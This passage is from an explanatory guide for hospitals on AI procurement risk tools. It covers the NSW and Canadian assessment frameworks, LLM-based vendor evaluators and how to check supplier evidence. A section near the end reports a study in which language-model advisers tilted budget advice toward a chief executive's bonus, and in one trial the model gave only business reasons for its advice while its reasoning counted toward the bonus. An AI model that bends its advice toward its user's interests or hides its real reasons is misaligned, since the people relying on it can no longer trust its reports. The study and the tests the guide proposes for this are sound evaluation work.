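The default rule puts everything in health in the high tier. This helps a state government sort its purchases, because it buys AI for parking permits as well as for cancer scans, but a hospital that applied the rule literally would put most of its clinical products in the same tier. By contrast, reviewers at Advocate Health, using questions written for a health system, rated about half of their products as low risk. A hospital can learn from the NSW level that a sepsis prediction tool needs outside review, but not whether to worry more about that tool or the one for skin photographs. CSIRO's account also doesn't make clear which tier an AI scribe would fall into, since a scribe is used in a clinic and handles sensitive data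 but need not diagnose anyone.

### The checks that a level sets off

The launch statement gives the example of a public chatbot that helps people apply for government services. The chatbot would be high risk because it could collect sensitive personal information and influence the advice people receive. The agency would have to complete a privacy impact assessment, cybersecurity and legal reviews, and work on accessibility, then submit the chatbot to the state's AI Review Committee.

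The agency cannot pick from this list. A case study by Apolitical, a network for public servants, describes this as the framework's main advantage over self-assessment, because an agency cannot answer the questions and then decide that nothing more is necessary. However, Apolitical wrote the case study with the help of AI, and it adds no evidence on how agencies behave in practice.

A "deep dive" follows the compulsory questions and draws on a bank of 349 focus questions. The tool shows staff only those relevant to their answers and adds any new risks they identify to a risk register. Digital NSW recommends the deep dive but does not require it, so a hospital can produce a high rating in 15 minutes without learning much about why the product is risky. An approver who receives a high-risk file with an empty deep dive should send it back.

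### What 2,400 test cases can show

CSIRO reports that the designers tested the logic on more than 2,400 AI use cases. Twenty were reference cases, for which the testers already knew the expected level. These reference cases came from real NSW projects, examples in the European Union's AI Act and databases of AI incidents. CSIRO concludes that the framework "consistently surfaces high-risk cases" and gives the expected results.

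CSIRO mentions no independent right answer for the other 2,380 or so cases. Running them can show that the logic handles a wide range of uses and where the layers disagree, but it can't show how often the risk level is wrong.

CSIRO gives no error rate for the 20 reference cases either. Even a perfect result would not rule out an error rate of 14%, because a tool that is wrong that often would still have about a 5% chance of rating 20 randomly chosen cases correctly (0.86 to the power of 20). The testers also chose cases with known risk levels rather than choosing at random. These are likely to be the clear cases, whereas hospitals most need help with products near a boundary between levels. Some of the test material also overlaps with the material behind the design, since the European AI Act and the incident databases both appear in CSIRO's diagram of the framework's sources.

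The claim about high-risk cases is not enough to judge the framework, because a tool that rated every product high-risk would never miss a dangerous one but would be useless for sorting them. A hospital would also want to know how many low-risk uses the framework rated too high, which CSIRO does not report.

The tests also began with a set of answers, so they do not show whether two people at the same hospital would answer the same way about the same product. CSIRO tried the questions on non-technical staff and found less fatigue and more clarity, but two people can both find a question clear and still answer it differently. CSIRO also helped to build the framework, so its tests are not independent.

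A hospital can run its own small check by having two analysts independently answer the 16 questions for ten past purchases, then compare the resulting risk levels. If they disagree on three of the ten, the hospital learns that the level can depend on who answers the questions, which it could not learn from the 2,400 cases.

### Sign-off and the Review Committee

Staff record the sign-off in an "Audit Record" in the final part of the workbook and save the file in the agency's records system. The current instructions have four risk levels (low, medium, high and critical), while Ward mentions only the first three. Agencies must enter high and critical uses in their AI register and refer them to a secretariat, which arranges the committee's review. Projects with budgets above $5 million get extra central oversight.

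The committee cannot approve or block a purchase. Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee* calls the committee's advice "advisory" and leaves full authority and accountability for the decision with the agency. Digital NSW's *AI Assessment Framework Guidance* (2024) places ultimate accountability on the agency's executives. The risk level therefore determines who must review a product, but a person at the agency still decides whether to buy it.

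Edward Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, chairs the committee, and its 12 listed members are strong on law, privacy, data science and security. Two have links to hospitals or clinics. One chairs the board of a fertility centre, and the other, an insurer's privacy chief, once served on a children's hospital's research ethics committee. No member's biography mentions treating patients, so a hospital should get its clinical opinion before it refers a product to the committee.

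The committee does seem to change what it reviews. Brookes reported in *NSW govt to refresh AI framework* that it passed a dozen assessments in its first year, including some from health, and that all of them needed changes first. Those were high-value or high-risk projects, so they do not show that ordinary purchases have the same faults. A dozen a year is also a small workload compared with Inova in Virginia, which adds at least that many AI features in a month.

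That workload may grow because the rule on referral has changed. Australian Government Architecture describes an earlier version under which agencies considered referral if the risk was still high after they had applied every safeguard. Now they must refer a product if the assessment itself comes out high or critical. Agencies can no longer avoid the committee by promising enough safeguards, but the committee receives more products whose risks the agency may already have under control.

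### Whether an agency can change its level

Staff answer a set of questions, and their answers determine the risk level, which in turn determines the duties that apply. Digital NSW's instructions contain no step for overriding the generated level, though that is not an explicit ban. An agency that thinks its level is wrong should ask the Office for AI before doing anything else.

An agency can still change the risk level indirectly. It can change the product, by switching off a function or adding a human check, and run the assessment again. Digital NSW requires a new assessment whenever the features, data, purpose or decisions change. The agency can also change its answers about the same product, either to correct a mistake or, improperly, to avoid the committee, and the final workbook may look the same in both cases. Hospitals should keep every completed version, with a note of who changed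 which answer and why.

It is easier for the hospital to treat a product as riskier than its score indicates. Because the hospital still makes the decision, it can give a medium-risk product the full review it would give a high-risk one, or refuse to buy it.

Older risk ratings also need care. In *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"*, iTnews understood that agencies would not have to reassess existing systems unless the systems had changed greatly. A hospital that borrows another's assessment of the same product may therefore be using a rating from when agencies judged the risk themselves.

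### What NSW Health adds

After a public hospital in NSW completes the workbook, any decision to approve AI "must follow advice" from the AI Advisory Service at eHealth NSW, the health system's digital arm, according to NSW Health. The hospital must document the decision and explain how the product meets state and national requirements. It must also address three points that concern value rather than risk: how the product contributes to value-based care, what specific benefits it brings to patients and staff, and how it improves on existing ways of working.

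"Follow" could mean that the approval has to come after the advice, in which case the hospital may disagree with the advisers and buy anyway. It could also mean that the approval has to comply with the advice, which would give the Advisory Service a veto that even the state's more senior committee doesn't have. A hospital should ask in advance which meaning applies.

High-risk products also go through more review steps in health. NSW Health's *Priority area 4* tells hospitals to escalate them to the Advisory Service, which sorts them for the Review Committee. The page also makes health organisations responsible for decisions about the AI they approve, and asks them to identify who procures it, who implements it and who is accountable for governing it.

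These pages belong to NSW Health's own AI framework, which is easy to confuse with the state's. The state framework is compulsory and produces a risk level. NSW Health's *Developing this framework* describes the health framework as setting out "recommended practices", and its *Frequently asked questions* states that the framework does not replace any existing approval process. A product with a completed state workbook can still need the hospital's usual privacy, security and purchasing approvals.

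### Canada's points and its one deduction

Canada's tool, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, is simpler and more open, so anyone can recalculate its result by hand. Federal departments must complete it for automated systems that make or support administrative decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines these as decisions that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Provincial hospitals don't have to use the assessment, but the Secretariat publishes it under an open licence, so anyone may adapt it.

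The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions that add risk points and 41 that add mitigation points.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, the people served |
| System | 9 | 17 | What the system can do, who developed it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it goes on learning |
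| Decision | 1 | 8 | The type of decision |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and income, and whether they are reversible |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security, steps against bias |
| **All risk areas** | **65** | **169** | |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | Whom the department consulted, and when |
| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 | Data quality, fair procedure, privacy |
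| **All mitigation areas** | **41** | **77** | |

Call the total of the risk points R and the total of the mitigation points M. The current score, S, is then:

- S = R, if M is less than 80% of 77
- S = 0.85 × R, if M is 80% of 77 or more

The department converts S to a percentage of the 169 points available, which determines the impact level. Up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and 76% or more is Level IV (very high).

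Suppose a department wants software that helps decide who qualifies for a health benefit. The department's answers add 12 points for the project, 10 for the system, 9 for the algorithm, 5 for the decision, 28 for impact and 30 for data, so R is 94. Its safeguards earn 61 mitigation points, just short of the 61.6 (80% of 77) needed for the deduction. S therefore stays at 94, which is 55.6% of 169 and puts the system at Level III.

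Now suppose the department consults one more group and earns a 62nd mitigation point. It then gets the whole deduction, so S falls to 79.9, or 47.3%, and the system drops to Level II. The previous 61 points had not changed the score, and the 15 still available would not change it further. For raw scores from 87 to 99, the deduction makes the difference between high and moderate impact. An analyst who receives a Level II rating should therefore ask for R and M as well, and check the mitigation answers closely if M is 62 or 63.

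Another weakness is how the tool scores unknown answers. A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is prudent for mitigation questions, since an unknown safeguard earns no credit, but for risk questions it makes the system look less risky. If the department in the example could not get answers to data questions worth 10 of its points, R would fall to 84, or 49.7%, and the system would be at Level II without any new safeguards. A hospital that reuses the tool should reverse this rule for the risk questions, because otherwise suppliers can get lower risk scores by withholding information.

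Like other composite scores, the total can also hide a very high risk in one area. A system with the maximum for both decision and impact and no points elsewhere would score 60 points, or 36%, which is only Level II. Such a system is unlikely to exist, but a milder version could plausibly exist. In NSW, by contrast, the first layer would rate a dangerous health use as high regardless of the other answers.

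Hospitals would need to adapt the thresholds as well as the questions. The designers had government services in mind, and some of their questions, such as whether the project needs new legal authority, may not apply to software that reads scans. If the hospital scores those questions as zero and still divides by 169, the percentage falls even though the product is no safer. The hospital should instead divide by the maximum points the product could have scored, then test the thresholds on products it already knows. It also needs a rounding rule, because the published bands leave gaps. For example, 85 points is 50.3%, which falls between Level II and Level III.

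### What each Canadian level requires

The level determines how much outside review a system needs. Level I needs none. For Level II and above, the department must commission a peer review and publish it, in full or as a plain-language summary, before the system goes into use. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) sets a minimum of one expert for Levels II and III and two for Level IV, and suggests allowing one to three months for the review.

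Reviewers first compare the questionnaire answers with the evidence to confirm the level. If the department needs to correct its answers, the reviewers wait until it has resolved the discrepancies before continuing. This check guards against the weaknesses in the formula, since an expert who asks for the data documents will notice that the department marked those questions as unknown. It does not help at Level I, where there is no peer review and some systems may have been placed because of wrong answers. A hospital could cover this gap by having someone recheck a random sample of its lowest-rated products.

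The guide requires reviewers to declare any conflicts of interest, which may include payment for the review. It also warns against two departments reviewing each other's systems. Under the guide, a department that rejects a recommendation should write a response explaining why and consider publishing it.

Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also requires departments to allow for human intervention once the system is running, as prescribed in its Appendix C. The higher the level, the more human involvement is required. The person involved is an official handling a client's case, not the one who decides whether to buy the system.

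Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive* (2024) makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or another senior official named by the head of the department, responsible for the assessment. The Secretariat's proposed wording from November 2024 added that the department must approve the results as well as complete and publish them. According to the tool's current page, departments should also obtain approval when they update an assessment.

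That official cannot choose another level. Safeguards added after the assessment do not lower the level, which can be changed only by completing a new assessment with updated information. Departments do the assessment at the start of design and again before the system goes into use, so that the published result describes what they built. A hospital buying a finished product could follow similar timing, with one assessment before it invites bids and another once it knows how the winning product will be set up.

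### Language models that rate suppliers

Both government tools depend on people answering fixed questions. An evaluator built on a language model can read company accounts, news and reviews by itself, which is attractive to a hospital with few analysts and many suppliers.

Joshi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-agent large language model framework for intelligent vendor evaluation*, describe such a system. They divide the work among several agents, each a copy of the language model Llama 2 with its own task. Four work in parallel:

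- The financial agent examines debt, liquidity, profit margins and cash flow.
- The risk agent considers regulatory and supply-chain problems, along with measures of how much the company's share price moves.
- The sentiment agent reads news and reviews and rates the mood from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive).
- The benchmarking agent compares prices, services and delivery records with those of competitors.

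A fifth agent, for strategy and decision, combines their results into a recommendation.

To calculate the sentiment score, the agent gives each emotional word a value, adjusts it for emphasis and negation, adds up the results, and divides the total by the square root of the sum of the squared values plus a constant. If one article contains a word worth +2 and another contains a word worth −2, with equal emphasis, the score is 0. A company that nobody has written about also scores 0. An analyst who sees a score near zero therefore can't tell whether a company's reputation is disputed or unknown, and many small AI suppliers will be unknown.

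The researchers tested the system on three Indian companies: Ajanta Pharma and Piramal Pharma, which make medicines, and Dr. Lal PathLabs, which runs laboratories. They did not assess any of them as a supplier of AI to hospitals. All three have published accounts and share prices, but a privately held start-up would have no share price for the risk agent to measure.

Piramal received 4.6 for both accuracy and coherence, while Dr. Lal PathLabs received 4.1 and 4.0. These ratings are for the text that the system wrote about each company, but Joshi and colleagues treat them partly as ratings of the companies and conclude that Piramal is the best-performing vendor. A clear and accurate report on a failing company should also score highly on both measures, so a high score is not a reason to buy from the company.

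The automatic measures have the same limitation. A report could match its reference text closely and still be wrong about whether the supplier will survive, because the reference could be wrong too. BLEU and METEOR compare the report's words with those of the reference, and BERTScore compares the meaning. Dr. Lal PathLabs came first on BLEU (0.19) and METEOR (0.14) and last on BERTScore (0.735), but the differences between the companies were tiny.

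The paper's risk figures are also inconsistent. It puts the "risk deviation" of Ajanta and Piramal at roughly 0.28 to 0.32 in one place, but elsewhere gives Piramal 0.761 and calls that low. It mentions checks against past purchases and simulations, but reports neither the number of cases nor an error rate. The paper is evidence that such a system can produce readable reports, but it gives a hospital no basis for relying on the recommendations.

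Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that missing or outdated data can distort the agents' results, that a scandal can still count against a company after people have forgotten it, and that an error by one agent can carry through to the final recommendation. This last problem is hard to spot from outside because the strategy agent may present a wrong debt figure in fluent prose. The analyst should therefore read the four separate results before the combined one, and trace at least the most important figures back to the company's accounts.

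The calculation is also harder to repeat than one based on a questionnaire. An evaluator that reads live news may give a different result next week although nothing about the supplier has changed, and language models can word the same findings differently each time they run. A hospital that uses such an evaluator should run it several times on the same material before relying on it. The hospital should also save the model's version, its instructions, the documents it read and the date. Without these records, nobody can later reconstruct why a supplier received its rating.

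## Checking the evidence behind the score

A hospital can calculate a score correctly and still be wrong about the product if the ratings behind the score are wrong. Before relying on a score, the analyst finds the document behind each rating and checks who wrote it. She also compares the patients in the supplier's tests with the hospital's own and lists what is missing. Rerunning the scoring tool or trying a second formula, to see whether the product stays in the same tier, is only worthwhile after these checks.

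### Tracing each rating to a document

HFMA's *AI Vendor Evaluation Form*, a template from an American association of healthcare finance managers, shows how easily a rating can become separated from its source. The form has ten criteria, a weight for each and a column for notes. It includes a completed example that scores three suppliers, A, B and C, where a higher total is better.

The notes column in the example is blank for all ten criteria, so nobody can tell why B earned 9 for model performance. The form defines a scale from 1 to 5, but the example uses marks out of 10. The weights are the words "high", "medium" and "low", with no numbers attached.

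The written conclusion doesn't follow from the marks either. C has the highest total, 76 points to B's 75 and A's 73, and it still leads if high, medium and low count as 3, 2 and 1. Yet the summary suggests C for administrative work and calls B a strong candidate for clinical use, although B has the lowest mark for clinical evidence. The summary also mentions "user experience" and "ethics", which are not among the ten criteria. There may be a sensible reason for preferring B, but an approver could not find it in the form.

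A useful note names the document, its date, the page and the version of the product it describes. A reader can check "Supplier's validation report, March 2026, page 14, version 3.2" in a few minutes. The version matters because the supplier may have tested a release that it no longer sells. If the analyst cannot find a document, she should label the rating as an opinion. When time is short, she should start with the ratings that, if wrong, would put the product in the wrong tier.

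A genuine document can also be irrelevant. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) warns American hospitals against relying only on standard questionnaires and security certificates. A certificate may show that a company controls access to its servers, but not how often its product misses sepsis. The Council, a coalition of private health organisations that advises the US government, tells buyers to ask about training data, bias, outside AI services and past model failures as well. It also wants hospitals to assess products they already own, since a software update can add AI to a device without triggering a review. The guide is voluntary advice from practitioners, including employees of device makers such as Philips and Boston Scientific.

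### What suppliers write about themselves

Much of the evidence in a purchasing file comes from the company that wants the contract. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines what such evidence contains by studying the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions that a coalition of US state and local governments created for suppliers. The coalition publishes many of the completed forms in a searchable registry.

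The researchers collected 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from suppliers and ten from public bodies. Two of the researchers independently used a three-point scale to score how much the answers disclosed, then settled their disagreements. Suppliers did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 FactSheets getting the top score. They disclosed less about training data, where 22 got the lowest score. One supplier wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods".

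The FactSheets were no better at reporting performance. Twenty-one gave no results, though 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy. Others gave a number, such as 90% accuracy in internal testing, but no way to interpret it. None of the reported tests used a public dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products on the same data. Some suppliers answered the performance question with time savings, which matter to a buyer but do not show how often the product is wrong.

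A reviewer could therefore often learn what a product was meant to do, but not how well it did it. The scores measured how much information suppliers disclosed, not whether the information was true, so a low score does not show that a product is bad. The figures show that this kind of document can leave out evidence of performance, but they are not an estimate of what a hospital will receive, because the products were for local government and suppliers of regulated medical devices may give hospitals more information.

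Suppliers had reasons for saying little. They expected competitors to obtain their answers through public records laws, which most worried small firms without legal departments. Many suppliers had built their products on another company's model and had no access to its training data. Some interviewees also saw the form as an advertisement. A hospital can address the worry about competitors by offering confidentiality where the law allows, but suppliers still can't disclose information they don't have.

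Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that the coalition use FactSheets to start a conversation, alongside audits and pilots, and advise against certifying quality on FactSheets alone. One supplier wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process". An analyst could ask who reviews the outputs, how many they check and what they have corrected. She should record the answer as the supplier's claim until someone else confirms it.

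Other customers can supply some of that confirmation. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends contacting existing healthcare customers and looking for public records of incidents. Suppliers tend to offer their happiest customers as references, so the analyst should also find other customers herself, for example through published contract award notices. Hospitals that stopped using the product may be the most informative.

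### Looking for similar failures elsewhere

When a new product has few customers to ask, buyers may still be able to learn from the failures of similar products. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes an experimental tool that matches a product to past AI incidents. A language model, GPT-4o, classifies the product by eight features, including its technology, field of use, setting and users. A ranking model then compares the product with 2,034 incidents from a public database and ranks incidents higher for each feature they share with it and for similar wording. The tool shows the five highest-ranked incidents by default, with suggested safeguards and invented scenarios of how something similar could happen with the new product.

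The researchers compared RiskLens with a simpler method that matched only wording. In 246 paired comparisons covering 50 products, GPT-4o judged the RiskLens incident more relevant 86.2% of the time. But GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance ratings used to train the ranking model, so GPT-4o and RiskLens may make the same mistakes. As a partial check, one researcher rated 50 of the pairs and a second verified the ratings. These ratings matched GPT-4o's choice in 86% of cases.

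RiskLens also missed a relevant case for a business intelligence platform. A search based on wording alone found the case of naviHealth, whose AI was used to deny insurance cover to patients who reportedly still needed care. RiskLens suggested an incident about ChatGPT's use of conversation data for training. GPT-4o selected the naviHealth case as the better match because both products could influence decisions with serious consequences.

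In a separate study, 21 people familiar with AI planned a risk assessment, used RiskLens and revised their plans. They rated the revised plans higher than their original ones, but the study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time spent thinking about risk. The products came from Product Hunt, a website where companies launch new software, and the researchers did not test RiskLens on hospital purchases.

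The tool is most useful for finding questions to ask about a supplier's claims. It ranks incidents but does not measure whether a product is dangerous, so it can show five incidents for a cleaning rota just as it can for a sepsis predictor. An analyst should not raise the risk score because of the number of matches. For each incident, she should ask what allowed the failure, whether the same conditions exist at her hospital and what would prevent a repeat. If the supplier names a safeguard, she can ask to see it working.

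The incidents the tool matches to a product depend on how the analyst describes it. If she pastes in a supplier's brochure that doesn't mention that an AI scribe also suggests referrals, the tool may not find incidents about missed referrals. She should write the description herself, from the functions the hospital plans to switch on. Even then, finding no relevant incident is weak evidence of safety, because incidents may have gone unreported.

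### Whether the tests match the hospital's patients

Even an honest, independent test may have used patients unlike those the hospital plans to use the tool on. Suppose a sepsis prediction tool is tested on 1,000 intensive care patients, of whom 100 develop sepsis. It catches 85 of them and raises 90 false alarms among the other 900, so about half of its alarms are correct. The hospital wants to use it on general wards, where only 20 in 1,000 patients develop sepsis. If the tool still catches 85% of sepsis cases and raises false alarms for 10% of other patients, it will catch 17 cases and raise 98 false alarms, so only about one alarm in seven will be correct.

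The test report would be accurate, but a rating of "good performance" based on it would mislead the ward. The tool could also do worse than this calculation suggests, because data quality and working patterns can differ between a supplier's demonstration and the buyer's setting, as the Health Sector Coordinating Council notes.

The analyst should therefore find out where and when each test took place, how many patients it included and how common the condition was among them. She should compare the test patients' ages, ethnicities and languages with those of the hospital's patients, and check that the test sites used scanners or record systems similar to the hospital's. An overall figure can hide a failure in a small group. If 30 of 1,000 test recordings contain a strong regional accent and an AI scribe fails on half of them, those failures lower its overall success rate by only 1.5 percentage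 points.

If no test site resembles the hospital, the analyst can ask for a test on local data before the product affects care, instead of recommending rejection. The Council's guide tells buyers to find out whether the supplier offers a separate test environment. Until the hospital has the local results, the analyst should note beside the performance rating that the evidence comes from a different population.

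### How to score missing evidence

A scoring tool needs a rule for unanswered questions, and that rule can determine a product's risk tier. Suppose a hospital rates products on five dimensions, each worth up to 20 risk points. A total below 40 is low risk, 40 to 69 is moderate, and 70 or more is high. A product gets 33 points on four dimensions, but the supplier has no evidence on how well it works for different groups of patients. If the hospital gives the missing dimension 0 points, the product totals 33 and is low risk, but if it gives the full 20, the total is 53 and the product is moderate risk.

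If the hospital gives the missing dimension no points, as Canada's tool does when a risk question's lowest option is worth zero, the product scores 33 and is low risk. If it leaves the dimension out and divides by the 80 points available, the result is 41%, which is moderate. If it assumes the worst score, the total is 53, which is also moderate, but a critical-dimension rule would then put the product in the high tier.

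Marking the evidence as unknown is accurate and doesn't penalise a small supplier for evidence it cannot provide. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026), a proposed inventory of what an AI agent can access and do, lets suppliers mark a field as unknown or not applicable. It argues that a form demanding full disclosure of commercial secrets would fail in practice, but warns that incomplete inventories can hide risks. If someone copies only the 41% into a spreadsheet, readers can't see that evidence is missing. Reporting the score as a range, here 33% to 53%, shows them that the missing evidence could change the tier.

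Scoring the gap as high risk removes the reward for withholding bad results and protects patients from a product that nobody has tested on people like them. But it can penalise small suppliers for reasons unrelated to safety. A start-up that builds on another company's model may be unable to describe the training data, while a large firm has the staff to put an answer in every box. The rule could then favour the firm with more paperwork over the one with the safer product, and paperwork has already overloaded some NHS panels. It would also send more products to the reviewers who have the least time.

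Asking the supplier for the evidence gives a small firm a chance to explain, but it takes time on both sides. The request needs a deadline and a stated consequence for missing it, or the purchase may go ahead before the supplier replies. In a tender, the hospital should ask every bidder for the same evidence and give them the same time to reply.

The right request depends on why the evidence is missing. If the supplier never did the test, the hospital can ask for it or run a pilot. If the supplier has the results but worries about competitors seeing them, it may agree to share them in confidence. If the product uses another company's model that the supplier cannot inspect, the hospital may be able to settle the safety question by testing the finished product locally, without the training data.

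A sensible rule would combine the three choices. The analyst would mark the evidence as unknown, request it by a fixed date, and score the dimension as high risk if the evidence bears on patient safety and hasn't arrived by then. Less important gaps can stay unknown, with the score shown as a range. This rule is based on reasoning about suppliers' incentives, not on a trial. The rule fits the Health Sector Coordinating Council's advice to list unmet requirements in a gap analysis and allow conditional approval. The Council also suggests a short set of essential questions for small and rural hospitals and the fullest assessment for products that affect life and safety. Asking fewer questions about low-risk products would also reduce the work for small suppliers.

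### Why a second formula can give a different tier

Once evidence supports the ratings, the analyst can test how much the tier depends on the formula. Dutta and Moharir did this with 13 open-source AI agents, none of them hospital products. Their main formula calculates a score out of 100 from six inputs, including how much an agent can do without a person, the sensitivity of its data and weaknesses in its oversight. They then scored the same agents with a second formula that used penalties and different weights.

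The two formulas placed the agents in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the orders are identical and around 0 means they are unrelated. But the formulas gave the same label, out of five possible labels, to only six of the 13 agents (46%).

Both results can be true because a correlation is based on rank order, while a label depends on which side of a boundary the score falls. The invented example below uses the same tiers as before.

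| Product | Formula 1 | Tier | Formula 2 | Tier | Same tier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | Low | 42 | Moderate | No |
| B | 38 | Low | 47 | Moderate | No |
| C | 45 | Moderate | 36 | Low | No |
| D | 62 | Moderate | 66 | Moderate | Yes |
| E | 75 | High | 82 | High | Yes |

E is the riskiest product and D the second riskiest under both formulas, and the rank correlation between the two is 0.7. But only two of the five products fall in the same tier under both. If the hospital lets low-risk products skip detailed review, A and B skip it under Formula 1, but only C does under Formula 2.

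Band boundaries matter most when scores bunch together, because a small change in weights can move many products across a boundary that falls within the group. The main formula put one of the 13 agents in the "High" band, none in the lowest or highest band, and the other 12 in the two remaining bands.

Dutta and Moharir conclude that human reviewers need to help set the thresholds, and that the score is suitable for deciding what to examine first, not for certifying an agent. With only 13 agents, the 46% is a rough figure, and two other formulas might agree more or less often. Whatever the exact percentage, a supplier that advertises a high correlation between its scoring tool and another has not shown that the two would put a product in the same tier.

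A hospital can run both formulas on past purchases and count how many change tier. For a new product, the analyst should report both scores and send the case for closer review if the tiers differ. A safety margin around each tier boundary also helps, but it can be too wide to be useful. In the example, the formulas differ by up to 12 points, and a margin that wide would include all five products. That would suggest the tiers are too narrow for the precision of the scores.

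Different sets of rules can place the same software in different risk tiers. The skin-photograph software that is high risk by default in New South Wales could be medium under the Health Sector Coordinating Council's definitions, because the Council lists clinical decision support as an example of medium impact when clinicians make the final decision. An analyst who borrows another organisation's tier should therefore check which definition it is based on.

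If two formulas both use the supplier's claim that a person approves every action, and the claim is false, their scores can agree but will both be wrong in the same direction. Using a second formula tests the weights and boundaries, so it cannot replace checking the documents.

### When the evaluator knows which answer its user wants

An evaluator built on a language model needs another check, because its advice may depend on who is asking. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested eight language models as business advisers to a fictional company. Every model had instructions to be objective, with two sentences specifying whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor.

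The models also received a document about a $250,000 bonus that the chief executive would get if the company's operating income reached $9.8 million. In some trials the company was on course to reach that target, and in others it was $30,000 short. The models then recommended how much to spend on a research programme, a marketing campaign or a piece of equipment. Spending less on research or marketing would raise operating income and could secure the bonus. The equipment served as a placebo because it was a capital purchase, which did not affect operating income in this exercise.

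The researchers completed 5,757 trials. When the bonus was at risk, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the research or marketing budget, on average. The extra cut was 4.3% for models reporting to the auditor and 3.5% for those reporting to the board. Recommendations for the equipment showed no detectable change, whoever the model reported to.

The difference of 3.8 percentage points between the chief executive and the auditor is weak evidence by itself, because its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.1 to 8.6. A follow-up with four models gives stronger evidence. The models still reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to him or to another executive. The extra cut was 12.2% when he got the bonus and 4.2% when the other executive did.

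The effect also varied between models. Five of the eight recommended significantly deeper cuts, by 9.5% to 18.8% of the budget, when the chief executive's bonus was at risk. The other three (o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku) showed no significant increase. Because So and Imas chose the models partly for their expected differences, and all eight are now old, the average does not predict how a current evaluator will behave.

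In the equipment case, the bonus did not depend on the purchase, so there was nothing to gain by changing the advice. The result therefore does not show that advice on capital purchases is unaffected by a user's incentives. A hospital purchase could be closer to the research case if, for example, a manager's annual target depends on having an AI scribe in use by December. The experiment did not involve hospitals or supplier ratings, but it gives buyers a reason to check whether their evaluator's ratings shift towards the answer its user wants.

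The simplest precaution is to keep that answer out of the evaluator's material. The analyst should remove the sponsor's name, the preferred supplier and any promised launch date from both the instructions and the attached files. The files need checking too because, in the experiment, an attached document contained the details of the bonus.

Some of this information may be impossible to remove. In the experiment, telling the models that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence their advice reduced the extra cut from 9.7% to 1.9% across four models. A general request to identify conflicts had a smaller and less certain effect. A hospital should therefore name the specific interest, such as the December target, instead of just asking for objectivity.

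The evaluator's explanation may not reveal the problem. In one trial, the model calculated in its working text how the cut would secure the bonus, but its explanation to the chief executive mentioned only business reasons. The omission does not prove deliberate concealment, as So and Imas caution, but it does mean that an analyst needs more than a reasonable explanation to show that the rating is independent of the user's wishes.

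She can test whether the chief executive's wishes affect the ratings by giving the evaluator the same supplier file with two sets of instructions, one stating that he hopes to sign this month and the other that he hopes to cancel the project. She should run each version several times. If the ratings consistently follow his wishes, she should leave the ratings out of the risk score and rate the supplier from the documents herself.

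## Choosing a rule for combining the score with human judgement

An analyst who has checked the evidence may still disagree with the score. Suppose an AI scribe scores 34 on the earlier scale of five dimensions worth 20 points each, where a total below 40 is low risk and 70 or more is high. The scribe gets 4 points on each of four dimensions. It gets 18 on the fifth because nobody has tested it on patients with strong regional accents. A third of the hospital's patients have such accents, so the analyst puts the risk at 72.

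The hospital should choose a rule for resolving disagreements between the score and human judgement before any scores arrive. Otherwise, anyone who wants the AI scribe can argue for whichever rule would lead to its approval.

### Six rules applied to one product

In the table, M is the tool's score, H is the analyst's rating on the same scale, and F is the final score or tier.

| Rule | Formula | Result for the scribe | Who in effect decides |
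|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | F = wH + (1 − w)M | 53 if w = 0.5, so moderate | Whoever sets the weight w |
| Critical-dimension rule | High if any dimension reaches c; otherwise the tier of M | High if c = 16 | Whoever sets c and whoever rates the worst dimension |
| Score fixes the minimum scrutiny | M sets the least thorough review allowed; the analyst then sets F | High, if a basic review reveals the gap | The analyst, in the time the score gives her |
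| Override towards caution only | F = the higher of M's tier and H's tier | High | The tool or the analyst, whichever gives the higher tier |
| Override both ways within limits | F = H, but no more than k points from M | 49 if k = 15, so moderate | The tool, except in close cases |
| Discussion with the score as one exhibit | None | Depends on the panel | The panel, or its most persuasive member |

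A weighted average takes seconds to calculate, and it cancels some of the random errors if the tool and the analyst make them independently. A weighted average works badly when only the tool or only the analyst has found something serious. At equal weights, a product that the tool rates below 40 can't reach the high tier even if the analyst gives it 100. The analyst's 72 would put the scribe in the high tier only if her rating had about 95% of the weight. An analyst who knows the tool's score can also exaggerate. If she sees 34 and wants a final score of 60 at equal weights, she can enter 86, and the file then contains a rating she doesn't believe.

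The critical-dimension rule keeps the accent problem visible whatever the other four ratings are. However, it requires extra reviews, and a single mistaken rating can trigger one.

When the score sets only the minimum level of scrutiny, the analyst can still use her own judgement and the hospital saves time on low-scoring products. Canada's federal government uses its impact levels partly in this way, to set how much peer review a system needs. The danger is that a product scored too low will get only a basic review, which may not include reading the supplier's test report. Without that report, the analyst would never have reached 72.

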